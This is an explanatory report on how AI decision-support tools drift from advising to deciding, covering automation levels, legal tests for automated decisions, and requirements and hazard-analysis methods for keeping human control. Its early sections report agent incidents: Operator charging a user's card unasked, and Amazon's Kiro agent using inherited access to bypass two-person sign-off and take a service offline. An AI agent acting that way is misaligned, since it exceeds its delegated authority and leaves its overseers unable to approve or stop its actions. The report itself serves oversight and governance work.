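# Keeping AI decision support advisory: how software development widens a tool's authority, and the controls that prevent it

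## What separates advice from a decision

A decision-support system is software that gives a person information, a score or a recommendation but leaves the decision to them. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems back to the 1970s. Early systems relied on intricate decision trees, while developers now tend to train them on large amounts of data. Their function has changed less than the way they are built. They condense the facts of a case, generate possible courses of action and rank them for a person to choose from. Armed forces, hospitals, banks and public offices all use them.

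Organisations often approve these tools on the condition that a person makes the decision. That condition can lapse during ordinary development and maintenance without anyone choosing to drop it.

In a hypothetical benefits office that receives 10,000 claims a month, a model scores each claim and recommends "pay" or "investigate". An officer reads the claim, sees the recommendation and decides. If the officer decides to investigate, the office suspends the payment until the inquiry ends, and the claimant may have to find another way to pay the rent. The suspended payment is an *effect*, meaning a change in the world outside the tool. A score in a database and the word "investigate" on a screen are not effects.

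A model is advisory only because of how it is deployed. If its output went straight to the payment system with no officers involved, the same model, with the same error rate, would suspend benefit payments by itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that autonomy is a property of the whole deployment rather than a fixed attribute of the model.

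Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) came to a similar view in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, which examines 695 publicly documented incidents with AI agents, software that takes actions towards a goal its user has set. In one incident, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. The agent bought a dozen for about $31 and charged his card instead of giving him a list of shops, which would have been advice. It could do this only because the set-up gave it a way to pay. Wang and colleagues conclude that the same model on the same task can fail differently under different configurations. They argue from examples, since they compared reported cases and did not run one model under several set-ups, but for the benefits office their conclusion is nearly self-evident.

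Whether a tool is advisory therefore depends on how software, people and procedures are arranged. In the benefits office, the tool is advisory only if the payment system takes suspension orders from officers alone, if officers have the file and the time to form a view, and if they can depart from the recommendation without being punished. Someone can break any of these conditions without changing the model. TechDispatch (2025), a briefing series of the European Data Protection Supervisor, also notes that adding a human to the process does not in itself ensure better outcomes.

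### Formal and actual authority

A tool's *formal authority* is what the approved documents allow it to do. For the benefits office, this might be a single sentence stating that the model may recommend, but only an officer may suspend a payment. The American Medical Association asked for similar statements in October 2026. Under its nonbinding framework, health-care providers would define what an AI system may do and what oversight it needs, according to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*.

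*Actual authority* is what the tool's output brings about, through other software or through people. It can easily differ from what the tool is authorised to do. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a system may have technical access beyond its authorisation, or may influence the person who has the right to decide. Written restrictions work only where procedures and technical controls enforce them.

A recommendation from a better model is still advice. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026), which treats the problem mathematically, separates what an AI system recommends from how much authority the recommendation should receive, and treats that authority as the quantity an organisation sets. If a new release of a benefits model makes better recommendations, the model still has no more authority to suspend a payment than it had before.

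*Authorisation* means a named person's recorded approval of one action in one case. An officer's approval to suspend one claimant's payment is an authorisation, but a director's earlier approval of the model is not, because it does not cover a particular case. An output is *advisory* if it has no effect on a case until a person has judged that case. If it takes effect without that judgement, it is an *executive decision*, even if it is labelled advisory.

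*Authority creep* is the unapproved growth of actual authority beyond formal authority. It can happen in the software, for example if another team writes a nightly program that reads the model's output and puts a hold on every payment marked "investigate". The output then reaches the payment by a *hidden route*, a path to an effect that passes through no authorisation and is absent from the approved design. Creep can also happen without a hidden route. Officers may approve every suspension within two seconds because the queue is long or because of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it deserves). Each file then contains an authorisation even though nobody has judged the case, so an auditor who checks only for missing approvals would not detect the problem.

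Wang and colleagues describe an incident of December 2025 that shows how much a tool's documented limits can differ from what it can actually do. Amazon assigned its Kiro coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent inherited an engineer's elevated access. With that access it bypassed the two-person sign-off normally required for production changes, although the requirement was still in place on paper. The agent began deleting and recreating an environment, and took a service of Amazon's cloud business offline in mainland China for roughly 13 hours.

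"Authority creep" is not an established technical term, and related ideas have several names. Wang and colleagues classify the Kiro case as "overextension of delegated authority", a category that covers 44 of their incidents and includes data leaks as well as unapproved actions. The Decision Lab's *Why do we keep handing more decisions to AI?* uses "delegation creep" for the habit of asking more and more of a familiar tool. For example, a manager who used AI to rephrase feedback might begin asking it for performance ratings.

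*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "authority creep" for something much narrower. In its constructed example, an insurer requires escalation (referral to someone more senior) for any account with three or more material exceptions. The software finds four. One step then establishes that two addresses belong to the same property, another removes a past loss as a duplicate, and another classes a discrepancy in floor area as immaterial. The routing program counts one remaining exception and lets the account through. No step exceeded its remit, but together they determined who would decide. This is one way actual authority can outgrow formal authority. The nightly program in the benefits office is another, and it involves no routing rule.

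*Function creep*, an older and better-known term, is the gradual use of a technology or body of data for purposes other than the one that justified it. It changes what a tool is for, whereas authority creep changes how much the tool's output decides. If a housing department starts using the benefits scores to choose tenants, that is function creep, even if a housing officer judges every application with care. If benefit payments begin to be suspended automatically on the basis of the scores, that is authority creep, because the purpose is unchanged but the scores have more authority. Both can happen at once, since a new user of the scores may never have asked who authorises which decisions.

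### Degrees of automation

For almost fifty years, engineers have graded the arrangements between a tool that informs and a tool that acts. The best-known scale, from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), has ten levels. At the lowest, the computer offers no help, and at the fourth it suggests one course of action. At the fifth, it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At the sixth, it gives the operator a limited time to object and then goes ahead, and at the tenth it acts and ignores the operator. The sixth level differs from the fifth in that the computer will act even if the operator has left the room.

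A single ladder of automation levels doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying the decision out. Each function has its own level, from manual to fully automatic. The benefits office automates the analysis of a claim and part of the selection of a decision, but an officer carries the decision out. The paper also stresses that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it, so showing an officer a recommendation changes the officer's job.

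Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to fellow human-factors researcher Kaber, agree with him that models built on human information processing, such as these, may not describe what operators of complex systems do. It is therefore safer to use the scales to describe what a design permits than to predict how people will behave when using it.

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, November 2026) sets out a five-level scale of clinical autonomy specifically for decision support. The level names below come from the paper, and the benefits-office versions are illustrations added here.

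| Level | Name | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The screen shows the claim and earlier payments, with no recommendation |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | The model recommends "investigate"; an officer who agrees writes the suspension order |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The software fills in the suspension order and sends it once an officer has approved it for this claim |
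| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The software suspends payments itself within set limits, for instance only where two claims share a bank account |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The software manages claims over months and adjusts what it suspends as results come in |

Liu and Liu call the line between A1 and A2 the action-enablement boundary. Beyond it, the software prepares an executable action, and a person must give explicit, informed authorisation for that specific case before the action is released. At A1, an officer who wants to suspend a payment must do it themselves, and if they do nothing, the payment continues. At A2, the software prepares the suspension order and the officer can issue it with a click. The officer still decides, but the software is now connected to the payment system.

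The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. Past it, the software may act without anyone approving the individual case at the time. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* draws the same distinction between drafting a set of orders for a clinician to approve and placing an order autonomously, which it treats as different levels of agency. Sheridan and Verplank's limited time to object also falls past this boundary, because failing to object is not the same as giving approval.

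A small code change or fault can turn an A2 system into an A3 system. An A2 system already has a finished order and a means of sending it, so a single approval check may be all that prevents it from doing so. If that check fails, or a developer removes it, the system sends the order and payments stop. The same fault in an A1 system would not stop payments, because the system has no order to send. An office that wants its tool to stay advisory therefore has reason to guard the boundary between A1 and A2 as well as the one between A2 and A3.

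Two other scales place the start of delegated action at a similar level. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* places it at Level 3 on a scale from L0 to L5. In *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents*, a guide for computer security managers, AI acts after approval at L2 and within set limits at L3. However, agreement among people who design scales is weak evidence that people who use them will agree. In their viewpoint article, Liu and Liu apply the levels to documented systems and hypothetical scenarios to illustrate the reasoning, and they call for independent evaluation of whether different people would classify the same system alike.

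### One product, several levels

Liu and Liu assign a level to each combination of task and action within the workflow where the software runs, rather than to a product as a whole. The level depends mainly on who or what has the authority to execute the action and whether a person authorises each case. The same benefits package might display a claimant's payment history (A0), recommend an investigation (A1), draft a request for a missing payslip that an officer releases (A2) and send deadline reminders by itself (A3). If a supplier called the whole package advisory, that would be accurate for the recommendation but not for the reminders.

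The security guide applies the same principle by sorting an AI system's actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, and setting autonomy separately for each. An agent can then read mailboxes on its own, while a person must approve each message it deletes. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, on robots in clinical care, similarly objects to a single autonomy label because it can hide differences in decision support, the execution of movements and human oversight.

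A tool can also advise in some cases and decide in others, even when the task is the same. Jia, Evans and Porter (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, propose an algorithm that acts autonomously for some patients and only supports the clinician for others, according to defined delegation criteria. These criteria determine much of the algorithm's authority. If someone loosens one of them, the algorithm decides for patients whom a clinician would previously have judged, even though the algorithm itself is unchanged.

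For Liu and Liu, A1 or A2 may remain the appropriate level for a tool, rather than a stage before it moves up the scale. They recommend that organisations record the permitted actions in an "automation scope of practice" and support any grant of authority with a safety case.

### Four routes from advice to decision

Suppose the benefits office has approved its model only for A1. The model's advice could still become a decision in four ways.

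New releases and changes to settings are the most visible ways a tool's authority widens. A new version might put a ready-made suspension order beside the recommendation, or an administrator might switch on an existing option that applies recommendations automatically.

Other software can do the same from outside. The payment system or a fraud register can start reading the "investigate" field and acting on it, and the people who maintain the model may not know that anything reads the field.

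A threshold can turn advice into a decision less visibly. It is a score at which the office treats a claim differently, for example by sending it to an officer or leaving it alone. If no officer opens the claims on one side of the threshold, the score alone determines their outcome, and whoever chose the threshold has in effect decided them all at once.

The last way advice can become a decision is through the conditions of review. The officer still approves each suspension, but the screen, the daily target and the length of the queue make it easier to agree with the tool than to disagree. This can happen without any change to the software.

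## When the law treats a recommendation as a decision

Courts and regulators do not have to accept an organisation's description of its tool as advisory. Several laws attach duties to automated decisions, and each must distinguish a decision from a recommendation that a person then acts on. Some of the tests depend on how people use the output in practice, and others on what the developer designed the software to do. The same benefits model can therefore be advice under one law and a decision under another.

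### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that includes safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) gave the leading judgment on what counts as a decision in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved.

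SCHUFA calculates scores that predict, for example, whether a person will repay a loan, and sends them to its business partners. A lender turned down a woman known in the judgment as OQ after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its partners, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts. Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to act against the company. OQ appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether the score was itself an automated decision.

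SCHUFA argued that its customer makes the decision, an argument any supplier of decision support could make. The CJEU rejected it under Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect the person. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include a calculated probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. To establish a significant effect, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. Where a lender "draws strongly" on the score in this way, producing the score is itself the automated decision.

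Under this reasoning, the scoring has to be automatic, rather than the refusal of the loan. The bank could point to an employee who had handled the application if the refusal were the only decision, but an employee who became involved after the scoring doesn't change how the score was made. No person judged OQ's case before the software produced it.

The Court also had a practical reason to treat the score as a decision rather than as preparation for one. People subject to an automated decision may ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ that information. The bank might have, but a bank generally does not know how the agency calculates its scores.

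The judgment is narrower than some summaries suggest. The CJEU did not study how banks behave or set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law commentary site, points out that the score counts as a decision because of a factual finding. If lenders gave a score little weight, it might fall outside Article 22. The Court also did not ban credit scoring. It left the Wiesbaden court to determine whether German law validly authorises the practice, which that court seriously doubted.

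Suppose the benefits office's model marks 500 of the month's 10,000 claims "investigate" and officers suspend 490 of those payments. That is 98% of the marked claims, which is close to the judgment's "almost all cases", and a suspended benefit can affect someone at least as much as a refused loan. The office could not defend itself by saying that officers suspend fewer than 5% of all claims, because the finding about the banks concerned applicants with insufficient scores, and the comparable group here is the 500 marked claimants.

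Officers could agree with the model in 98% of cases without relying on it, if the model were very accurate and they judged every file independently. The CJEU did not have to distinguish reliance from independent agreement, because the question it received already assumed strong reliance. To show independent judgement, an office would need evidence other than the agreement rate, such as assessments that officers wrote before they saw the recommendation.

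Unlike in SCHUFA, the benefits office also both runs the model and makes the final decision. It holds the case file and the information about the model, so the claimant has somebody to ask. The Court's broad reading of "decision" still helps the claimant, but the judgment does not directly settle cases where the score never leaves the organisation. If the office bought its scores from a company, the facts would be much closer to SCHUFA's, and the company might be making automated decisions.

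The CJEU returned to credit scoring in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data, and that disclosing a complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. A developer whose score counts as a decision must therefore be able to explain individual results in terms a claimant can follow.

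### The US rule for clinical software

American law on clinical software starts from the design of the tool. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, but in 2016 Congress exempted some decision support through the 21st Century Cures Act. The agency explains how it reads the exemption in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that does not bind courts or developers. Software is exempt only if it meets four criteria:

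1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support health-care professionals, or give them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

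The independent-review criterion is the closest of these to the SCHUFA test, since both concern how much weight the software's output carries in the final decision. But they require different evidence, because SCHUFA's score counted as a decision based on how banks used it, while the American criterion concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible.

To meet the requirement that clinicians be able to review the basis of a recommendation, the FDA recommends that developers state the tool's purpose and its intended users and patients. They should identify the inputs and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. For each patient, the output should include relevant facts and identify any missing information, such as an unavailable test result. The agency adds that some developers may need usability testing to check whether clinicians can carry out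 this review.

One of the agency's examples shows how much disclosure it expects. A tool analyses patients' records, including their latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options for a clinician to consider. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, the decision is not urgent, and the clinician has the time and training to assess the underlying studies. The tool still fails because the developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, gives too little detail about the development and validation data, and does not identify the variables that most influenced the recommendation. Although a clinician could reject the list, they could not examine the reasons for it.

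Software can fail one of the four criteria without making decisions. A program that analyses CT scans is a device even if a radiologist examines every scan, because it fails the criterion on images. An exemption does not prove that clinicians exercise judgement. The FDA's recommendations concern what clinicians can see and understand, and a hospital could buy an exempt tool and still press its staff to accept everything the tool suggests.

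### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its guidance twice that month, replacing the 2022 version on 6 January and issuing a corrected version on 29 January.

The most publicised change concerns software that recommends a single option. In 2022 the FDA expected exempt software to offer a list of options. Under the current guidance, software that outputs a specific diagnosis or treatment still fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules for devices if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. It gives the example of software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

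Under the new policy, software that gives a single recommendation still fails the criterion, but the FDA is choosing not to regulate it, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) explain in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* goes further than the guidance by presenting such software as potentially exempt from the definition of a device. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the agency can withdraw its leniency if it sees a need. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) adds that the FDA has not explained how developers should establish that only one option is appropriate. A developer who relies on the policy therefore has less security than one whose software meets all four criteria.

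The FDA also changed the criterion under which it excludes software for time-critical use, from the third criterion in 2022 to the independent-review criterion now, because a clinician who must act quickly is unlikely to have time to check the basis of a recommendation. Gonzalez and Newberger noticed that the 6 January version still contained a stray reference to time-critical use under the third criterion. The FDA removed such references on 29 January, calling this a minor correction.

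The result for developers is much the same as before. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from smoking history, blood pressure and similar facts may benefit from the new leniency. If it predicts an event within the next 24 hours, it remains a device the FDA intends to regulate. The agency does not say where between these cases a prediction becomes time-critical.

The FDA moved its guidance on automation bias from the third criterion to the fourth on 6 January, and the 29 January text keeps it there. The agency says this bias can lead a clinician to follow bad advice, or to fail to act because the software gave no prompt. It considers the level of automation and the urgency of the decision when it assesses whether a clinician can review a recommendation independently.

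Cooley objects that the FDA supports its concern with a single aerospace paper from 2004, published before smartphones were common, and that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work. The criticism of the evidence has some merit, since one old paper from another field cannot establish how strong the bias is in today's hospitals. But the FDA's more basic point, that people in a hurry have less time to check, hardly depends on that paper.

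The American rule does not apply to benefits, but its review criterion is easy to apply to them. If the officer's screen shows only the word "investigate", the officer can refuse to suspend the payment but cannot examine the reasons for the recommendation. The screen would come much closer to meeting the criterion if it also showed which facts raised the score, which records were missing and how the model had performed on similar claims.

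The office's queue would be harder to assess. A benefits claim is rarely as urgent as a stroke, but an officer with less than a minute for each claim may have even less time to think than an emergency doctor. Because the FDA asks about intended use, a developer could satisfy the criterion by designing for an unhurried, well-informed reader, and the office could then set a daily target that leaves no time for such reading.

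### Human involvement in British law

The UK inherited Article 22 from the EU but has since replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose provisions on automated decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Parliament did not define "meaningful", but whoever applies the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling determined the decision. Ministers may specify by regulation which arrangements count as meaningful involvement.

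*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, states that a token check by a person is not enough. A competent reviewer has to examine the case promptly and in a meaningful way. In the benefits office, an approval within two seconds would almost certainly fail this standard, whatever the file records. Review by an officer who reads the claim, understands the score and sometimes departs from it would probably meet it. Evidence of such review would include the time officers spend on files, their training, and the reasons they record.

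A solely automated decision is easier to justify in the UK than in the EU. The office may generally make one if it informs the claimant, allows them to make representations and contest the decision, and gives them access to human intervention. The rules are stricter for sensitive information such as health data, which a disability claim may well contain. For a decision using such information, the office needs either explicit consent or a combination of legal grounds that includes a substantial public interest.

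The same Act uses a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence them. An officer who clicks "approve" without reading the file has had that opportunity, so the two-second approval that fails the general British test would pass this one.

### Influence, replacement and principal basis

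The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including evaluating people's eligibility for essential public benefits. Under Article 6(3), a listed system can be exempt from the high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing" the outcome of decision-making. The Act gives four situations in which the exemption may apply, such as when the system performs a narrow procedural task or a preparatory task for an assessment. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market.

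This exception could not apply to the benefits model, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The model profiles claimants by automatically evaluating their circumstances and likely conduct. It would still be high-risk even if officers ignored half its recommendations. A program that only sorted incoming claims by date might qualify for the exception, since that is a narrow procedural task.

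The California privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making technology cover software that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the software's output to make a decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. An earlier draft would also have covered software whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, but the regulator dropped that wording. The rules apply to businesses, so they would not reach a public benefits office, but they could reach a private lender with similar software. The lender would then need to show that its reviewers meet all three conditions.

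Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, governs the use of AI by US federal agencies. It classes AI as high-impact when the output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The agency must then meet minimum requirements, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment and human oversight. Because oversight is a requirement for high-impact AI, an agency cannot avoid the classification merely by adding a reviewer. The classification depends on how much the decision rests on the output, so the useful evidence is a record of what else the reviewer considered and how often that changed the result.

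### One model under seven tests

The table shows how the tests differ by keeping the benefits model the same and changing only the officers' behaviour. It assumes that each test covers the benefits office. The classifications are illustrative, and no court has ruled on facts like these.

| Test | Officers read the file and often disagree with the model | Officers read the file but almost always follow the model | Officers approve within two seconds |
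|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the CJEU reads it | Probably not an automated decision | Probably an automated decision | Automated decision |
| UK general test, "meaningful human involvement" | Not solely automated | Uncertain | Solely automated |
| UK test for intelligence services | Not entirely automated | Not entirely automated | Not entirely automated |
| EU AI Act, "materially influencing" | High-risk because of profiling | High-risk because of profiling | High-risk because of profiling |
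| California, "substantially replace" | Outside the rules | Probably outside the rules | Within the rules |
| M-25-21, "principal basis" | Probably not high-impact | Probably high-impact | High-impact |
| FDA review criterion, by analogy | Depends on what the software lets officers review | Depends on what the software lets officers review | Depends on what the software lets officers review |

The tests differ most for the officers who read each file but almost always follow the model. California's rules concern the reviewer, and these officers understand the output, consult other information and have the authority to disagree. The European judgment and the American memorandum concern how much weight the output carries, and here it appears to settle nearly every case. British law could go either way, because the officers are clearly involved but profiling largely determines the result.

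For a lawyer to determine which duties apply to such a tool, its developer would need to record separately whether reviewers are able to disagree with the output and how much the output actually determines what they do. The label "human in the loop" would not be enough. Reviewers may have every power that California requires but seldom use it. They may also depart from the model often while knowing so little about it that their disagreements are close to guesses.

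A developer can prepare some of this evidence alone before release, including the description of inputs and validation that the FDA recommends and the assessment that the AI Act requires of a provider claiming the exception. But only the organisation that uses the tool can supply agreement rates, review times and the reasons officers give. SCHUFA's scoring became a decision because of how its customers used the scores. A supplier in the same position would need a contractual right to find out what happens to people with adverse scores, because its customers could change the tool's legal status without any change to the software.

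## Writing the limits of authority into the requirements

The requirement "the tool only advises" can't be tested because it doesn't specify an action, a person or a case. A development team has to turn it into specific statements that the tool could fail to meet in a test. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed eighteen senior practitioners for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*. One was a consultant on underwater robots whose customer wanted autonomous operation at the press of one button. The consultant said the project would have to break that request into 250 testable parts.

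### The intended-use statement

Teams usually start from an *intended-use statement*, which sets out what a tool is for, who uses it, on which cases and in what role. For the benefits model it might read:

> The model scores benefit claims and recommends "pay" or "investigate" to trained benefits officers. Officers use the recommendation together with the claim file when they decide whether to suspend a payment. The model does not score appeals, and no other department may use its scores.

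Most of this is easy to turn into tests. A tester can submit an appeal and check that the software returns no score, or log in from the housing department and check that the scores stay hidden. The tool's role is harder to test, because "together with the claim file" describes what officers do, which the software can't guarantee.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, has required a statement of this kind through its certification programme for electronic health record software. The regulation, reproduced in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), covers predictive tools that a developer supplies as part of a certified product. The developer must state whether the output is a prediction, a classification, a recommendation or something else, and must name the intended use, patients and users. It must also state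 the tool's intended role in decision-making, such as "informs, augments, replaces clinical management". Finally, it must describe the tool's known risks and limitations, and the tasks, situations or populations for which it cautions against using the tool.

The regulation lists the three roles without defining them, so "augments" could describe either a tool that recommends an order or one that fills it in. Developers can also complete the entry in words that can't be tested. EHRYourWay, a supplier of health record software, lists the role of its feature that suggests diagnoses using an OpenAI model as "Informational only" and adds that the feature is "not intended to replace clinical judgment". Testers can't observe an intention, so a testable version would state that a suggested diagnosis stays out of the patient's record, the bill and any referral until a clinician selects it, and that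 closing the screen discards it.

The requirement also does not cover some hidden routes. According to ONC, a certified developer need not describe predictive tools that others supply, even if their output reaches clinicians through the developer's software. A clinician could therefore see two recommendations on one screen, only one of which has a stated role.

### The American requirement ends in December 2026

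The requirement remains in force only until 28 December 2026, when ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule published in October, takes effect. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, the rule removes the duties to support these descriptions, to let selected users read and change them, and to manage the risks of predictive tools. Hospitals that still want a statement of a tool's role will probably have to ask for it in their contracts. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) predicts that contracts and market expectations will replace certification for many of the capabilities the rule drops from certification.

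The agency, then called ASTP/ONC, gave several reasons when it proposed the change in December 2025 (ASTP/ONC, 2025). It had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one of these descriptions, and developers had told it that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use them. It had once forecast savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis prediction, but it now found no research showing that the descriptions had improved how hospitals chose or used AI. It also cited a presidential order to remove barriers to American AI.

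Others wanted to keep the descriptions. The California Attorney General (2026) compared them to a nutrition label, and TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked the agency to keep the criterion unchanged.

The agency's evidence is weak. Hospitals had only begun to receive products with these descriptions at the start of 2025, the regulation required access for only a limited set of users, and the lack of published evidence may only mean that nobody published access records. Still, it is plausible that busy clinicians don't read such documents, and an office should not count on its officers to read them either. An intended-use statement can be useful even if no officer reads it, as long as developers write tests from it.

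### A table of authority

An intended-use statement covers the whole tool, but a tool can have different authority over different actions. A *table of authority* gives each action its own row. The table below is an invented example for the benefits office, whose software includes the scoring model and some simpler functions.

| Task or action | What the software may output | Who may act, and on what evidence | Forbidden | If data are missing or the officer is absent |
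|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the claim and earlier payments | The records, with their dates and sources | The assigned officer | Hiding records because of the score | The screen marks the gap |
| Recommend "pay" or "investigate" | A score, a recommendation and the facts behind them | The assigned officer, after reading the file | Closing a claim or changing a payment because of the recommendation | No recommendation without income and identity records; the claim waits for an officer |
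| Suspend a payment | Nothing | The assigned officer, on a fact in the file other than the score | Suspension by a program; one approval for several claims | The payment continues; a deputy takes the claim after two working days |
| Request a missing document | A draft letter | The assigned officer, after checking the file | Sending a draft that no officer has released | The draft waits; a deputy takes it after two working days |
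| Remind a claimant of a deadline | A standard letter | The software, seven days before a deadline that an officer has set | Setting or changing a deadline | No letter if the address or deadline is missing |
| Lift a suspension | A notice that the inquiry has lasted 21 days | The assigned officer, on the findings of the inquiry | Lifting or extending a suspension without an officer | A senior officer takes the case on the next working day |

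The software must not produce any output towards a suspension, because the office has approved the model only to make recommendations. If a developer later adds a ready-made suspension order to the screen, a colleague can point to the specific cell in the requirements table that the change contradicts.

The evidence column prevents an officer from citing the model's score as the reason for following the model. Software can enforce part of this by rejecting a suspension order that cites no document from the file, but it can't check whether the officer understood the document.

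Missing data need their own column because code always does something with a blank field, even if nobody has decided what it should do. If a programmer lets the software read a missing income figure as zero, the model will score a claimant who forgot a payslip as though they earned nothing. A tester can delete the income record from a test claim and check that the recommendation disappears.

Whether to keep paying marked claims while no officer is available is a policy choice. If payments continue, the office may pay money it never recovers. If they stop, the model's mark alone is enough to suspend a payment. At the earlier figure of 500 marked claims a month, or about 25 each working day, suspending them during a two-day closure would leave about 50 people without a payment, without anyone having judged their claims. The director should make this choice, since a developer who has to pick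 a default will probably pick the one that is easiest to program.

### Deriving requirements from unsafe actions

A team that fills in such a table from memory will probably miss something. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, is more systematic. Leveson treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even if every component works as designed. For example, the nightly program that puts a hold on every payment marked "investigate" could cause such a failure while running perfectly.

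Leveson and John Thomas set out four steps in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). In the first, analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are the system states that could lead to those losses. For the benefits office, the losses are claimants going without money they are owed and the office paying money it does not owe. The hazards include a suspended payment to an entitled claimant, a continuing payment to someone who is not entitled, and a suspension that no officer has judged.

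The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. In the benefits office, the director sets policy and targets for the officers and approves releases of the model. The officers command the payment system, which can suspend or resume a claimant's payment. In the other direction, the payment system reports the status of each payment, claimants send documents and complaints, and officers report errors to the director and the developers. The model reads the claim file and sends the officers a recommendation, but it sends no commands to the payment system.

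Each controller acts on beliefs about what it controls. Leveson calls these beliefs the controller's *process model*. For example, an officer might believe that a claimant has an undeclared job. A tool's recommendation can create or strengthen that belief, so an advisory tool can contribute to a wrongful suspension even if it sends no commands.

The diagram's accuracy depends on how well the team knows the system's real connections. If the team copied the diagram from the approved design, it would omit the nightly program, which is a second line of command into the payment system. To catch the program, the team would have to start from something like the list of accounts that can write to the payment database.

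In the third step, the analysts ask how each command could be unsafe. STPA has four categories for this, and the table applies them to "suspend payment".

| How the command can be unsafe | Example | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The officer follows a "pay" recommendation although the claimant has died | The software shows a registered death and withholds the recommendation "pay" | Submit test claims with a registered death and the lowest possible score; none may show "pay" |
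| Someone or something gives it when it causes a hazard | A suspension takes effect although no officer has judged the claim | The payment system refuses a suspension order without an officer's approval of that claim | Send one order without an approval and one with an approval copied from another claim; both payments must continue |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | An order takes effect after the claimant has sent a payslip that settles the officer's doubt | An approval lapses if the file changes before the order takes effect | Approve a test suspension, add a payslip, then release the order; the payment must continue |
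| It stops too soon or lasts too long | A suspension continues after the inquiry has cleared the claimant | A suspension ends after 28 days unless an officer reviews the file and renews it | Move the test system's clock forward 29 days; the payment must resume |

The 28-day limit contradicts the table of authority, which forbids the software to lift a suspension without an officer. Resuming payments by timer is an executive decision, even though it favours the claimant. The office could approve the timer and change that row of the table, or it could drop the timer and have a senior officer review every suspension at 28 days. If the developers had added the timer because it seemed humane, they would have widened the software's authority without approval.

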